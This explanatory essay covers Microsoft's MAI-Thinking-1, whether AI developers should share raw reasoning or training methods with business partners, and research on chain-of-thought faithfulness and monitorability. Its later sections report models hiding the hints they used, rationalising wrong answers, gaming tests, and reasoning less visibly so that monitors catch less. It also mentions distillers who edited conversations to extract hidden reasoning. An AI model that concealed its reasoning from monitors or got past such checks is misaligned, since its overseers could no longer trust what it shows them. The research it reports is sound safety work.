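According to Wenxuecity, Suleyman's team reproduced some of OpenAI's results in the months after the call, without waiting for the documents. Simonyan's group also began using chain-of-thought techniques to improve its models' answers, the site reported. By March 2025 the group was training reasoning models that could compete with OpenAI's. Microsoft was also testing models from Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta as possible replacements for OpenAI's in Copilot, its AI assistant.

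Microsoft announced a reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, in June 2026 and opened a public preview in August. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) emphasizes that the company trained it "without distillation from third party models", on the principle that a model should learn its abilities rather than inherit them. Avoiding distillation was a change of policy. Microsoft had distilled OpenAI's models to make Phi and adapted DeepSeek's R1 to make MAI-DS-R1, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*.

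The training went like this:

1. Microsoft trained a base model on 30 trillion tokens of text, and then on another 3.55 trillion. Most of the text was written by people, and more than half of it was code.
2. It made three specialists from the base model by reinforcement learning: one for science and mathematics, one for coding and the use of tools, and one mainly for helpfulness and safety.
3. The specialists wrote their own chains of thought and earned rewards for correct solutions, code that passed its tests, and sound judgment.
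4. Microsoft trained a single model on the output of the three specialists. This is distillation too, but from its own models.
5. A last round of reinforcement learning made the combined model safer, improved its style and taught it not to refuse too many requests.

The third step closely resembles the recipe DeepSeek published for R1-Zero. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME, against 95.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 99.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. It trailed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek on graduate-level science. Rivals also did better on agentic coding, although Microsoft reports that MAI-Thinking-1 matched Opus 4.6 on one coding benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. In a blind comparison over 1,276 tasks, professional raters preferred its answers to Sonnet 4.6's. It is clearly a better model than o1, which did much worse on the 2024 AIME.

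So Microsoft could do without o1's reasoning text. It is harder to say whether it needed the documents. Microsoft's claim that it built MAI-Thinking-1 without distillation doesn't rule out use of OpenAI's research, because a company can avoid training on other models' output and still use methods it learned from a partner. Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's confidential methods until at least April 2026, by which time most of the work on the model must have been finished. Nothing published shows that it used them. Microsoft stresses that it built its own reinforcement learning software, and the October 2025 limits on computing power gave it a reason to keep OpenAI's intellectual property out of its models.

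The delay gives a rough idea of how much the documents might have helped Microsoft. MAI-Thinking-1 appeared 21 months after the preview of o1, and Mediafax's *Microsoft lansează noi modele de AI, pentru a deveni independent de OpenAI*, a Romanian report based on the news agency AFP, puts it about a year and a half behind the pioneers. Suleyman, however, told Semafor in 2026, "We got here in six months," and added that Microsoft had matched the state of the art of a few months earlier. He seems to be counting from the new contract, which Inc. Russia quotes him as saying had freed Microsoft to pursue superintelligence about six months before. Inc. Russia also reports that the old terms had limited the computing power Microsoft could use to train a model. Six months is too short, since his team was already training reasoning models in March 2025, but the limit probably did slow Microsoft down.

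Failed training runs and the loss of senior researchers also delayed Microsoft, and better documentation would not have prevented all of that. DeepSeek published its recipe for R1 a few months after the call, but Microsoft took almost another year and a half to release a reasoning model trained from scratch. This suggests that data, computing power and engineering took up most of the time, and that a lack of instructions was not the main obstacle. OpenAI's documents would probably have saved Microsoft some months of experiments in late 2024, when nobody had published a comparable recipe, and much less after that.

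*Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Microsoft was sending some requests in its apps to its own models instead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. In 2024, then, OpenAI had been dealing with a future competitor, regardless of what the contract entitled Microsoft to know.

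## Should a developer reveal the reasoning to a business partner?

Microsoft's dispute with OpenAI depended on contract terms that outsiders haven't seen. A company still negotiating with a developer can choose its terms, and what it should ask for depends on whether it needs the raw reasoning or the training methods.

In a hypothetical case, a software company sells insurers an agent that assesses claims. The agent runs on a developer's model, which the company has a five-year contract to use. The agent refuses a valid claim for a flooded kitchen, and the insurer asks why.

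### What the partner can argue

Payment alone doesn't give a business partner a right to read a model's raw reasoning, though the partner will probably make that argument first. The argument has some force because reasoning tokens usually make up most of the bill, but every customer pays for them and hardly any get to read them. A partner's advantage is that it can ask for access before it signs. Payment is an even weaker argument for revealing training methods, just as buying a medicine doesn't entitle the buyer to the process for making it. An investor that financed the research has a better claim, but it still needs clear contract terms.

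The flooded kitchen is a better argument for revealing the reasoning. The company is accountable to the insurer, which is accountable to the claimant and perhaps to a regulator, but none of them can read the model's reasoning. It might show that the model had mistaken a burst pipe for groundwater, or had never opened the plumber's report. The developer could offer to read the reasoning itself and report the cause. That is workable for one serious incident, but the company would be relying on a report from the business whose model may be at fault.

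A narrower arrangement, in which the developer decrypts the reasoning only for disputed claims, might suit both sides. The company already holds an encrypted copy of the reasoning for every claim, provided it saved what the server returned. At 30 disputed claims a month, the developer would reveal 360 texts a year, all about insurance, and the company couldn't pick them for their value as training material. Muennighoff and colleagues, by comparison, needed 1,000 well-chosen examples to train s1. Anthropic describes no such service in its guide, but its server already decrypts these strings whenever a conversation continues, so offering one should be technically easy.

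Training methods would explain little about one refused claim, but they might explain a pattern. If the agent rarely asks claimants for missing documents, it would help to know that the developer had penalized unnecessary questions in training, as OpenAI did with requests for confirmation in several GPT-5 models. The company would also want to know whether any grader had read the reasoning, since that affects how much it can trust the reasoning. A developer can answer such questions in a sentence or two without handing over its reward software. A partner could list these questions in the contract and require the developer to answer them again for every new model.

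A partner that wants to adapt the model needs more from the developer. If it only rewrites the model's instructions, the raw reasoning is enough, and summaries may be too. If it trains the model further on its own claims, it needs training software and some idea of what the earlier training rewarded, because the new training may conflict with it. The developer can do the work itself or provide a tool that runs on its own servers. Either option keeps the developer's methods secret but limits the partner to changes the developer allows.

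The company's product also stops working if the developer goes bankrupt or withdraws the model. That is a reasonable worry, and Microsoft's board had a similar one, but neither kind of disclosure addresses it well. Raw reasoning doesn't keep a product running, and in an emergency it would mainly be useful for training a replacement, which is what the developer fears. Training methods help only a partner that can afford to train a large model. The company needs the weights and the software to run them, and only if the developer fails. Business software contracts often deal with this through escrow, in which a neutral third party holds the code and releases it if the supplier goes out of business. An escrow for a leading model's weights would need far better security than one for accounting software.

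### What the developer can argue

The developer mainly worries that the partner will become a competitor, as Microsoft did. A partner with the raw reasoning could train its own model on it. The developer can forbid this in the contract or charge for it, and has some ways to detect it, such as the secret associations that Ma and colleagues planted.

Training methods are harder to protect, because no test of a finished model shows which documents its engineers had read. Companies discussing a merger often use a "clean team", people who may read the other side's secrets but have to stay away from competing work. That would suit the insurance software company, but it would not have suited Suleyman, who was in charge of building Microsoft's own models.

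A developer can't take back what a partner has learned. This is a limited problem with raw reasoning, since the partner can delete the files when the contract ends, and the text loses value once a better model comes out. However, deleting the files doesn't undo any training the partner has already done on them. The problem is worse with training methods. An engineer who has learned when to stop using rewards based on human preferences, which DeepSeek worked out by experiment, can use that knowledge on the next model and at the next employer. Still, methods also lose their value when somebody else publishes them.

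A leak becomes more likely with each partner that receives the information. If each partner independently has a 2% chance per year of leaking, the chance that at least one of n partners leaks in a given year is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 2% for one partner, 18% for ten and 64% for fifty. A partner that knows a training method could leak all of it, while a partner given raw reasoning could leak only the texts it holds. A developer could therefore reasonably share raw reasoning with many partners and its training methods with only one or two.

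The developer may also object that the reasoning contains other people's information. This is a weak reason to refuse the insurance software company, which would mostly see claimants' details that it had already sent to the model. The objection is much stronger when a partner wants reasoning from requests it didn't make. For example, a cloud host might want to study the model's reasoning for everyone who uses it through the host's service, and those customers may never have agreed to that. A description of the training methods would contain little customer data, although a full account could reveal which companies had supplied data under confidential terms.

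### What the law protects

A company can share a trade secret without losing legal protection for it. Under the American Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret, and if it has economic value because others don't generally know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. European Union law has similar conditions. The US Supreme Court said in *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974) that information remains secret when the owner reveals it in confidence to someone with an obligation, even an implied one, not to use or disclose it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the court said that an owner who tells people with no such obligation loses the right to the secret.

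OpenAI could have given Microsoft documents about o1 without losing trade secret protection, as long as Microsoft had a duty to keep them confidential. The case for raw reasoning is less clear, because a single chain of thought about a flooded kitchen has almost no value as a secret, though a million of them together might. A developer that shows the text to anyone who opens an account, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would struggle to argue that the text is secret. A developer that gives it only to a few companies under signed confidentiality terms has a better argument, which is a legal reason to prefer such contracts to open access.

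Trade secret law doesn't forbid independent discovery or reverse engineering, and it stops protecting a method once somebody else publishes it. DeepSeek's paper would have ended protection for any part of OpenAI's recipe that it matched. The owner also has to prove that the other company used its secret, which is difficult when the secret is in people's heads. Some confidentiality agreements have a "residuals" clause, which lets staff use whatever they remember without looking at the documents. Such a clause does little harm to a file of a million reasoning texts, which nobody can memorize, but it could ruin the protection of a training recipe, because the most useful parts may fit on a page.

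### A rough calculation

A developer can weigh these considerations with a simple rule. Let P be what the partner pays for the disclosure, and G the developer's share of the extra profit that the joint product makes because of it. Let p be the chance that the partner becomes a rival, and L the profit the developer then loses because the disclosure helped the partner catch up sooner. The developer should disclose if

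P + G > p × L

The figures below are invented. They assume that each month of lead over this partner is worth $100 million to the developer.

| | Raw reasoning | Training methods |
|---|---|---|
| Payment, P | $50 million | $200 million |
| Developer's share of the joint gain, G | $100 million | $50 million |
| Chance of rivalry, p | 40% | 40% |
| Lead lost if the partner becomes a rival | 2 months | 10 months |
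| Loss, L | $200 million | $1,000 million |
| P + G | $150 million | $250 million |
| p × L | $80 million | $400 million |
| Result | Disclose | Withhold |

The second result is easy to reverse. If a clean team cuts the chance of rivalry to 20%, the expected loss from disclosing the methods falls to $200 million, and the developer should disclose. The risk of a leak can reverse the result again. A leak would help every competitor, so suppose it would cost the developer $5 billion. A 2% chance of a leak then raises the expected loss by $100 million, to $300 million.

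The biggest uncertainty is how long the method would stay secret if the developer didn't disclose it. If somebody else publishes a comparable method after three months, the developer can lose at most three months of its lead by disclosing. L falls to $300 million and the expected loss to $120 million, less than half of what the developer gains. OpenAI was in roughly this position with o1, because DeepSeek published its own recipe a few months after Suleyman's call. But OpenAI couldn't have known that in 2024, and a developer that expects to keep its lead for years will reasonably ask for far more.

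### Why the two sides struggle to agree on a price

At the original 40%, the developer in the example should sell its methods for any payment above $350 million. If they are worth $500 million to the partner, any price between those two figures would benefit both companies. But the partner may have no way of knowing the methods' value. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in his 1962 essay *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. A buyer doesn't know the value of information until it has the information, and by then it has acquired it without paying.

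Training methods fit this description well. "We used large-scale reinforcement learning" is worth nothing to a buyer, and the detail that would persuade it to pay might be the one it needs. An investor that pays in advance, as Microsoft did, avoids part of Arrow's problem, but the developer then has less reason to explain its methods well, and the investor can't easily tell what the explanation leaves out. According to the source in Windows Central, Microsoft didn't know what questions to ask.

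Raw reasoning is easier to sell because the seller can offer a sample. A partner could read 100 of 100,000 texts, or train a small model on those 100, and still want to buy the rest. The sample should be much smaller than the thousand examples used to train s1, though.

Confidentiality agreements help with Arrow's problem because they let the buyer look at the information while the seller keeps its legal rights. But a company working on the same idea may not want to look, since the seller could later accuse it of using the secret when it had reached the idea independently. The developer could instead sell the result of its knowledge, either by having its engineers help build the partner's model or by letting the partner train on the output of the developer's model.

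### Apple's access to Gemini

Apple appears to have bought the second of these from Google. In January 2026 the two companies announced a multi-year partnership in which Apple would base its own models on Gemini, according to Bathgate's *Google's Apple deal is a major seal of approval for Gemini*. Earlier reports put the price at about £1 billion a year according to Bathgate, or about $1 billion according to other sources.

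In March The Information reported that Apple had "complete access" to Gemini "in its own data center facilities". The passage, quoted in Gruber (2026), cites one person with direct knowledge of the arrangement as saying that Apple can use this access to make smaller models. According to MacRumors' *Apple Can Create Smaller On-Device AI Models From Google's Gemini*, Apple can have Gemini perform a series of tasks, collect the answers and a rundown of the reasoning, and train smaller models on both. Apple can also edit Gemini to respond the way it wants. This has not gone entirely smoothly, because Google tuned Gemini for chatbots and coding, which doesn't always match what Apple needs.

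These accounts all come from the same report, so they don't confirm one another, and they differ on an important detail. The "rundown" that MacRumors mentions could be a summary, while The Decoder's *Apple gets full Gemini access* describes the chain of thought itself. The difference hardly matters if Apple runs Gemini on its own machines, because it could then record every token. The smaller models learn to produce text similar to Gemini's and may do so by quite different computations, so MacRumors overstates when it writes that they learn Gemini's "internal computations".

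Apple has since confirmed part of this. In June its vice president for AI, Amar Subramanya, told reporters that Apple had trained four of its five new models on proprietary data with reinforcement learning and "refined" them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models", according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). That leaves open whether the outputs included reasoning. Apple would have reason to want it. Apple says one of these models, which runs on its devices, has 3 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues found that models of 7 and 8 billion parameters learned more from full reasoning than from answers alone on most tests.

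The fifth and strongest model runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud rather than in Apple's own buildings. Apple required a setup in which the chips couldn't read the contents of its servers. If this works as Apple describes, neither company sees requests from the other's customers, which would remove the objection about other customers' data.

The Decoder comments that Apple is paying for what Chinese companies allegedly do in secret. A payment of a billion dollars a year would cover a 40% chance of Google losing up to $2.5 billion a year, before counting any gain to Google from having its technology in Apple's products. Apple competes with Google in phones and assistants, but it uses its models mainly in its own products. A 3-billion-parameter model is also far from rivaling Gemini, though Subramanya said the fifth model's quality is similar to that of Gemini's best.

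### Full reasoning by special contract

Anthropic once had an arrangement for customers far smaller than Apple. When it introduced summaries with the Claude 4 models in May 2025, it invited users who needed raw chains of thought for advanced prompt engineering to contact its sales team about a "Developer Mode". It said that only about 5% of thought processes were long enough to need a summary. Anthropic said it introduced the summaries to keep the reasoning visible to users "while better securing our models" (Axios, *Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown*, 2025).

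By October 2025, Anthropic was offering the full text only "in rare cases", again through the sales team. In a draft guide to Anthropic's models, published in January 2026 for its European cloud, Amazon told customers to ask their account team.

The offer no longer appears in the September 2026 version of the same guide, which is now mostly about how to limit the length of the reasoning. AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, which covers newer Claude models on Amazon's cloud, doesn't mention it either, and warns that some models return no text even when a customer asks for a summary. Anthropic may still make private arrangements. However, its *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* says that the raw chain of thought is never returned for those two models.

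Anthropic gives Mythos 5 only to approved customers and leaves out the safety classifiers that make Fable 5 decline some requests, but it still withholds the model's raw reasoning from these customers. Concern about harmful content is therefore an unlikely reason for withholding it. Preventing distillation is a more likely reason, although Anthropic may have found it easier to have one rule for everybody.

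A business partner doesn't get more access to Claude's reasoning by buying Claude through another company. Anthropic introduced its checks for edited conversations because distillers had used such edits to make Claude decrypt and print its reasoning, and the checks also cover accounts at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. With Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, they apply to every account. Anthropic first applied them to accounts created from August 31 onwards, since it saw the most abuse among new accounts. That suggests a partner it has known for years is a smaller risk and could have more access.

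### Why Microsoft's request was different

Microsoft probably already had most of what Apple reportedly got from Google, so the two cases don't show that Google was more generous to its partner than OpenAI was. Microsoft ran OpenAI's models on its own servers and had distilled them to make Phi. Suleyman was asking for training methods, and nobody has reported that Google told Apple how it trained Gemini. Apple used its own data and reinforcement learning, and got text from Google to improve the result.

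The timing also differed. Suleyman made his request when OpenAI's method was most valuable. By the time Apple signed with Google, anyone could download a good reasoning model and read its raw reasoning, so Google was giving up less.

OpenAI also had more to lose than Google, because it depends almost entirely on being ahead in AI, while Google has search and other businesses. Microsoft sells AI to the same businesses that OpenAI does. But Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI and would have shared in any loss, as Apple would not have with Google, and this should have made OpenAI a little less worried about revealing the reasoning to Microsoft.

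The deals also differ in what the payment was for. Apple reportedly pays an annual fee for explicit permission to distill Gemini, and both companies can reconsider when the contract ends. Microsoft's investments bought a bundle of rights, with no known separate price for an explanation of o1, so OpenAI would have gained little by providing one beyond keeping its partner happy. A fee for each set of documents, or a deadline for delivering them after each launch, would have given OpenAI a reason to write them.

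## What can an outside reader conclude from the reasoning?

Suppose the developer agrees to the insurance software company's request and decrypts the agent's reasoning about the flooded kitchen. The text runs to 6,000 tokens, cites the policy's exclusion for groundwater and ends in a refusal. The insurer will ask whether that exclusion is really why the agent refused. The text alone can't settle this, because the reasoning a model writes down may not be how it reached its answer. Researchers have measured how often that happens, and how much a reader can detect despite it.

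### Faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness is how far the chain of thought states what led the model to its answer, while monitorability is how well a reader can use it to predict or detect what the model does. Guan and colleagues explain that monitorability requires the text to contain the relevant information and the reader to understand it. Raw reasoning does not meet these conditions if it leaves out the deciding fact or states it in a form nobody can follow.

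A chain of thought can leave out steps and still let a reader detect problems. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. To multiply 32 by 12, for instance, the model writes 32 × 10 = 320, then 32 × 2 = 64, then 384. It must have used 2 × 2 = 4 to get 64, so the text isn't fully faithful. But any reader who knows the multiplication table can follow it, and would notice at once if the second line gave 66.

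The kitchen claim is similar up to a point. The agent might write that water came up through the floor and that the groundwater exclusion therefore applies, without explaining the step between them. A claims adjuster can supply that step, compare it with the plumber's report and find the mistake. But if the claimant's postcode changed the decision and the text never mentions postcodes, the adjuster can't discover that by reading it.

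OpenAI therefore cares about faithfulness only where it affects monitorability. Guan and colleagues call full faithfulness too strict a requirement, and hard or impossible to measure. But researchers can measure one part of it by giving a model a reason for its answer and checking whether the model mentions that reason in its chain of thought.

### The hint test

In April 2025 Anthropic published a test of this kind on two models whose raw reasoning it could read, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1:

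1. Put a multiple-choice question to the model.
2. Put the same question again with a hint about the answer. Some hints were neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors option A, or invented metadata containing the answer. Others were meant to be worrying, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer and could decide whether to use it.
3. Keep the cases in which the model really used the hint. In one, Claude answered D without the hint and C with it.
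4. Read the reasoning and count how often it mentions the hint.

| Share of reasoning texts that mention a hint the model used | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| All types of hint | 25% | 39% |
| "Unauthorized access" type | 41% | 19% |

Reasoning that omitted the hint was on average much longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving it out to save space. They also mentioned the hint less often on harder questions. Anthropic then trained Claude on difficult mathematics and coding problems, expecting that a model that relied more on its reasoning would also report it more fully. Claude mentioned hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one test and 20% on another.

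In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. In Anthropic's example, the model has to say which of four things increases cancer risk. The hint points to fish, which is wrong, and the model writes a long argument for fish.

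Given these results, an outside reader learns much more from finding a reason in the text than from not finding one. Suppose a hint decides one answer in five, and the reasoning never mentions a hint that the model didn't use. If the text mentions a hint, the reader knows that it decided the answer. If it doesn't, and the model mentions the hints it uses 25% of the time, as Claude did, the probability that a hint decided the answer is still 0.15 ÷ 0.95, or about 16%. The reader's estimate was 20% before reading, so 6,000 tokens of reasoning have barely changed it.

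An outside reader can learn more from many reasoning texts than from one. If a hint decided ten answers and each text had a 25% chance of mentioning it, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. An insurer that reads the reasoning for hundreds of claims would probably discover that the model takes postcodes into account, though it couldn't tell which refusals they had caused. But if each text had a 2% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of a mention in ten texts would be only 18%.

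The hints in Anthropic's test were artificial, and the models didn't need written reasoning to use them. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* concludes that, in such settings, monitoring the reasoning might help people notice undesired behavior but is unlikely to catch rare, catastrophic behavior reliably.

### When a model has to write things down

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model's reasoning may be readable. On hard tasks, a transformer needs the text as working memory. On easier tasks, the model may tend to write out its reasoning even though it doesn't need to. A reader can depend on the reasoning being readable much more when the model needs to write it down.

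The hint test measures only the habit, since a model can copy an answer from a hint in a single run of the network. The result is different when the hint is itself a calculation that the model has to carry out. Emmons and colleagues first described this pattern, and Dhoot reports in *Where does hint following and concealment arise* that it held across eleven models. The models followed simple hints, even wrong ones, without needing to mention them, but hints that required computation showed up in their reasoning.

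The insurance agent probably needs written reasoning to compare a plumber's long report with four pages of exclusions, but it could treat one postcode worse than another without any. Its raw reasoning should therefore be a fairly good guide to errors in reading the documents but a poor guide to bias. Unfortunately, bias is what a regulator is most likely to ask about.

Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning, the text may leave out something relevant. Korbak and colleagues warn that a reader could see only harmless-looking steps, and that a clean chain of thought is therefore not strong evidence that a model is safe.

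### How much reading the reasoning adds

Anthropic asked whether the reasoning mentions one planted fact. OpenAI asked a broader question, how much better a monitor does with the reasoning than without it. A monitor here is another language model that reads the record of what the first model did. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations in 24 test environments, of three types:

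- **Intervention.** The tester changes one thing in the input, and the monitor has to work out why the behavior changed. Anthropic's hint test is of this type.
- **Process.** The task has only a few possible solutions, for instance a mathematics problem that can be solved only with certain theorems. Experts list them beforehand, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- **Outcome property.** The tester can check some property of the result independently, such as whether a program cheats its tests, and the monitor has to predict it.

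OpenAI's g-mean² score multiplies the share of real cases that a monitor flags by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that flags 80% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

Intervention tests also have to estimate how many instances of the behavior the change caused, because it doesn't cause all of them. If the kitchen claim were run 30 times with its real postcode and 30 times with one from a richer district, the agent might refuse 21 times in the first set and 9 times in the second. The effect of the postcode would be 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and 0.4 ÷ 0.7 is 57%, so about 12 of the 21 refusals would be due to the postcode. A monitor should then find evidence of the postcode in about 12 of those refusals, not all 21.

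With only 30 runs, chance can produce effects that aren't real. Guan and colleagues found many of these false effects in the original scores. OpenAI now uses 18 of the 30 runs to decide whether an effect is real, requiring it to exceed 1.96 standard errors, and measures monitorability on the other 12. The postcode effect would pass, at about 2.6 standard errors. The change removed an apparent drop in monitorability late in one training run, which appeared because the old method was scoring noise after the model had mostly stopped showing the behavior.

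In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Monitors also benefited more from extra time to reason when they could read the chain of thought. OpenAI concluded that most leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable, though not perfectly. Monitorability was very low, however, on a test of whether the reasoning shows that a model is telling users what they want to hear. The full paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, also reports a check on the method, in which the evaluations could pick out simple models that researchers had deliberately trained to have obscure reasoning.

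Two other findings matter to a company that buys access. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor, and a smaller model that reasoned at length could perform as well as a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computing cost a "monitorability tax". The insurance software company could pay it, but that would make little sense if it couldn't read the longer reasoning.

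OpenAI also tried asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way. This helped the monitor more when it read the new reasoning that the model wrote before replying than when it read only the reply. Customers who ask a commercial model to explain its decision get only the reply.

OpenAI compared its models with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and a small model that had learned from R1. It chose these three models from other developers because their full reasoning was available. Outsiders also need the full reasoning, so they can repeat these measurements on open-weight models but not on the commercial models that most companies use.

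### Can a model shape what it writes?

A model's reasoning is better evidence if the model can't easily adapt it to a reader. In March 2026, OpenAI and researchers from three universities tested how well models can control their reasoning, which OpenAI calls controllability. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes more than 13,000 tasks, each combining a problem from an existing test with an instruction about how to write the reasoning. For example, the model might have to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning, or write its reasoning entirely in lowercase. The score is the share of reasoning texts that follow the instruction.

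OpenAI reports that 13 models followed instructions about their reasoning between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a higher maximum, 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* lists among the 13. The figures probably differ because OpenAI's 15.4% limit applies to "current" frontier models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a year old by then. The same models followed such instructions in their final answers 38% to 69% of the time, so they understood them. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the term "XOR", used it, noted in its reasoning that it had done so, and then used it four more times.

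Larger models had somewhat more control, and longer reasoning reduced it. In one small open model, reinforcement learning on mathematics cut the score by more than a factor of ten. Telling a model that someone was monitoring it raised the score by at most four percentage points. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major problem for monitoring at that time, but said it didn't know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low. Scores at OpenAI soon rose.

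| OpenAI model | Reasoning texts that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 60.9% |

These figures, from Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, are for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens. They are comparable with one another but not strictly with the March range, because length affects the score. Following an instruction to write in lowercase is also very different from misleading an auditor. But the change removes a reason OpenAI had given only six months earlier for trusting the text.

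### "A new and fragile opportunity"

About 40 researchers had warned in July 2025 that this might happen. Their paper (Korbak et al.), which Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed, calls readable reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. According to the paper, people can read the reasoning to catch misbehavior, to glimpse a model's goals before it acts on them, and to find faulty tests, for example when a model has memorized the answers or realized that someone is testing it.

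The paper also gives reasons why the opportunity may not last. Much larger-scale reinforcement learning could make the text drift away from ordinary English, because a reward for correct answers doesn't depend on whether people can understand the working. Training directly on the reasoning or adopting new network designs could also make the text less informative.

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models), and consider them when deciding what to train and release. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, agrees that monitoring is useful but easily lost, and should be one layer of safety among several.

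Published measurements would help readers who never see the reasoning judge how far to trust a clean report from the developer's own monitor. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes four indicators: how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect problems with it, and how much better they do with it than without it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each left out at least one, but each indicator had been reported by at least one of the three, so none is impractical to report.

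### Astra

In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model used recurrent depth, which lets the network repeat part of its processing internally before it produces the next token. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), which quotes TechCrunch, notes that Astra reportedly made only limited use of the technique.

Researchers at Redwood Research were alarmed mainly by where this could lead. Buck Shlegeris, its chief executive, wrote that he didn't know whether Astra was much less monitorable than earlier models, but that OpenAI could now increase the recurrence enough to destroy monitorability. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition math problems without writing anything down, according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

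Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He, Greenblatt and Shlegeris had all signed the 2025 paper. OpenAI told Axios that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was not intentional (Mills, 2026, *AI models are becoming unknowable*).

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and that its reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card's phrase "a substantial decrease". OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehavior in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. That is encouraging, but some of the monitoring that produces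 these flags relies on the reasoning, so the drop in flags could partly reflect lower monitorability.

The disagreement is about the cause. Korbak, who worked at OpenAI when Astra came out, attributed the drop to a jump in the model's intelligence rather than to its design or to training on the reasoning. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), accepts that capability explains much of the drop but argues that it is too large to fit the earlier trend. He also points out that OpenAI's March study found that reinforcement learning reduces a model's control over its reasoning, yet control then rose as OpenAI did more reinforcement learning.

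The British government's AI Security Institute tested how well Astra solves mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning, rating the problems by how long a person would need to solve them. Mowshowitz puts the result at about 30 minutes, while he would have expected five to nine minutes given Astra's general ability. The institute cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. If the figure is right, someone reading Astra's reasoning could miss mathematical work that would take a person half an hour.

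If recurrent depth is making the reasoning text less informative, OpenAI can use less recurrence and other developers can avoid it. If the cause is greater ability, every developer's reasoning text will become less informative as its models improve. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, conceded in December that stronger base models can do more reasoning internally without showing it in the text, according to ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. He still expects monitors to catch specific kinds of misconduct, such as tampering with tests, if developers strengthen the monitors along with the models.

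### OpenAI's study of four factors

OpenAI's November study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra lists four factors that affect monitorability: pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data.

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers measure how well it does this by perplexity. If a model gives the tokens that actually come next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is (1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8)^(−1/3) = 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and OpenAI found that it also goes with more ability to reason without a chain of thought. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for this link and asks every leading developer to publish its own figures, as OpenAI has.

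This finding supports the view that ability is at least partly to blame, which is bad for readers because developers lower perplexity to make better models. The finding on reinforcement learning is harder to interpret. In March, reinforcement learning reduced a small model's control over its reasoning, but OpenAI reported in November that it can increase control. The March result came from one 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, so it may not apply to large models with broader training.

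A model's control over its reasoning is only a rough guide to its monitorability. Inc. Russia reports that in some trials, models with more control were no better at getting past monitors. Bakker and Anwar's experiments suggest that further training may also recover some of the lost monitorability.

Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, adds a cause beyond the four factors. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Because it is less clear where the reasoning stops, OpenAI's rule against training on it becomes harder to apply. He describes OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring the reasoning as "progressively diminishing".

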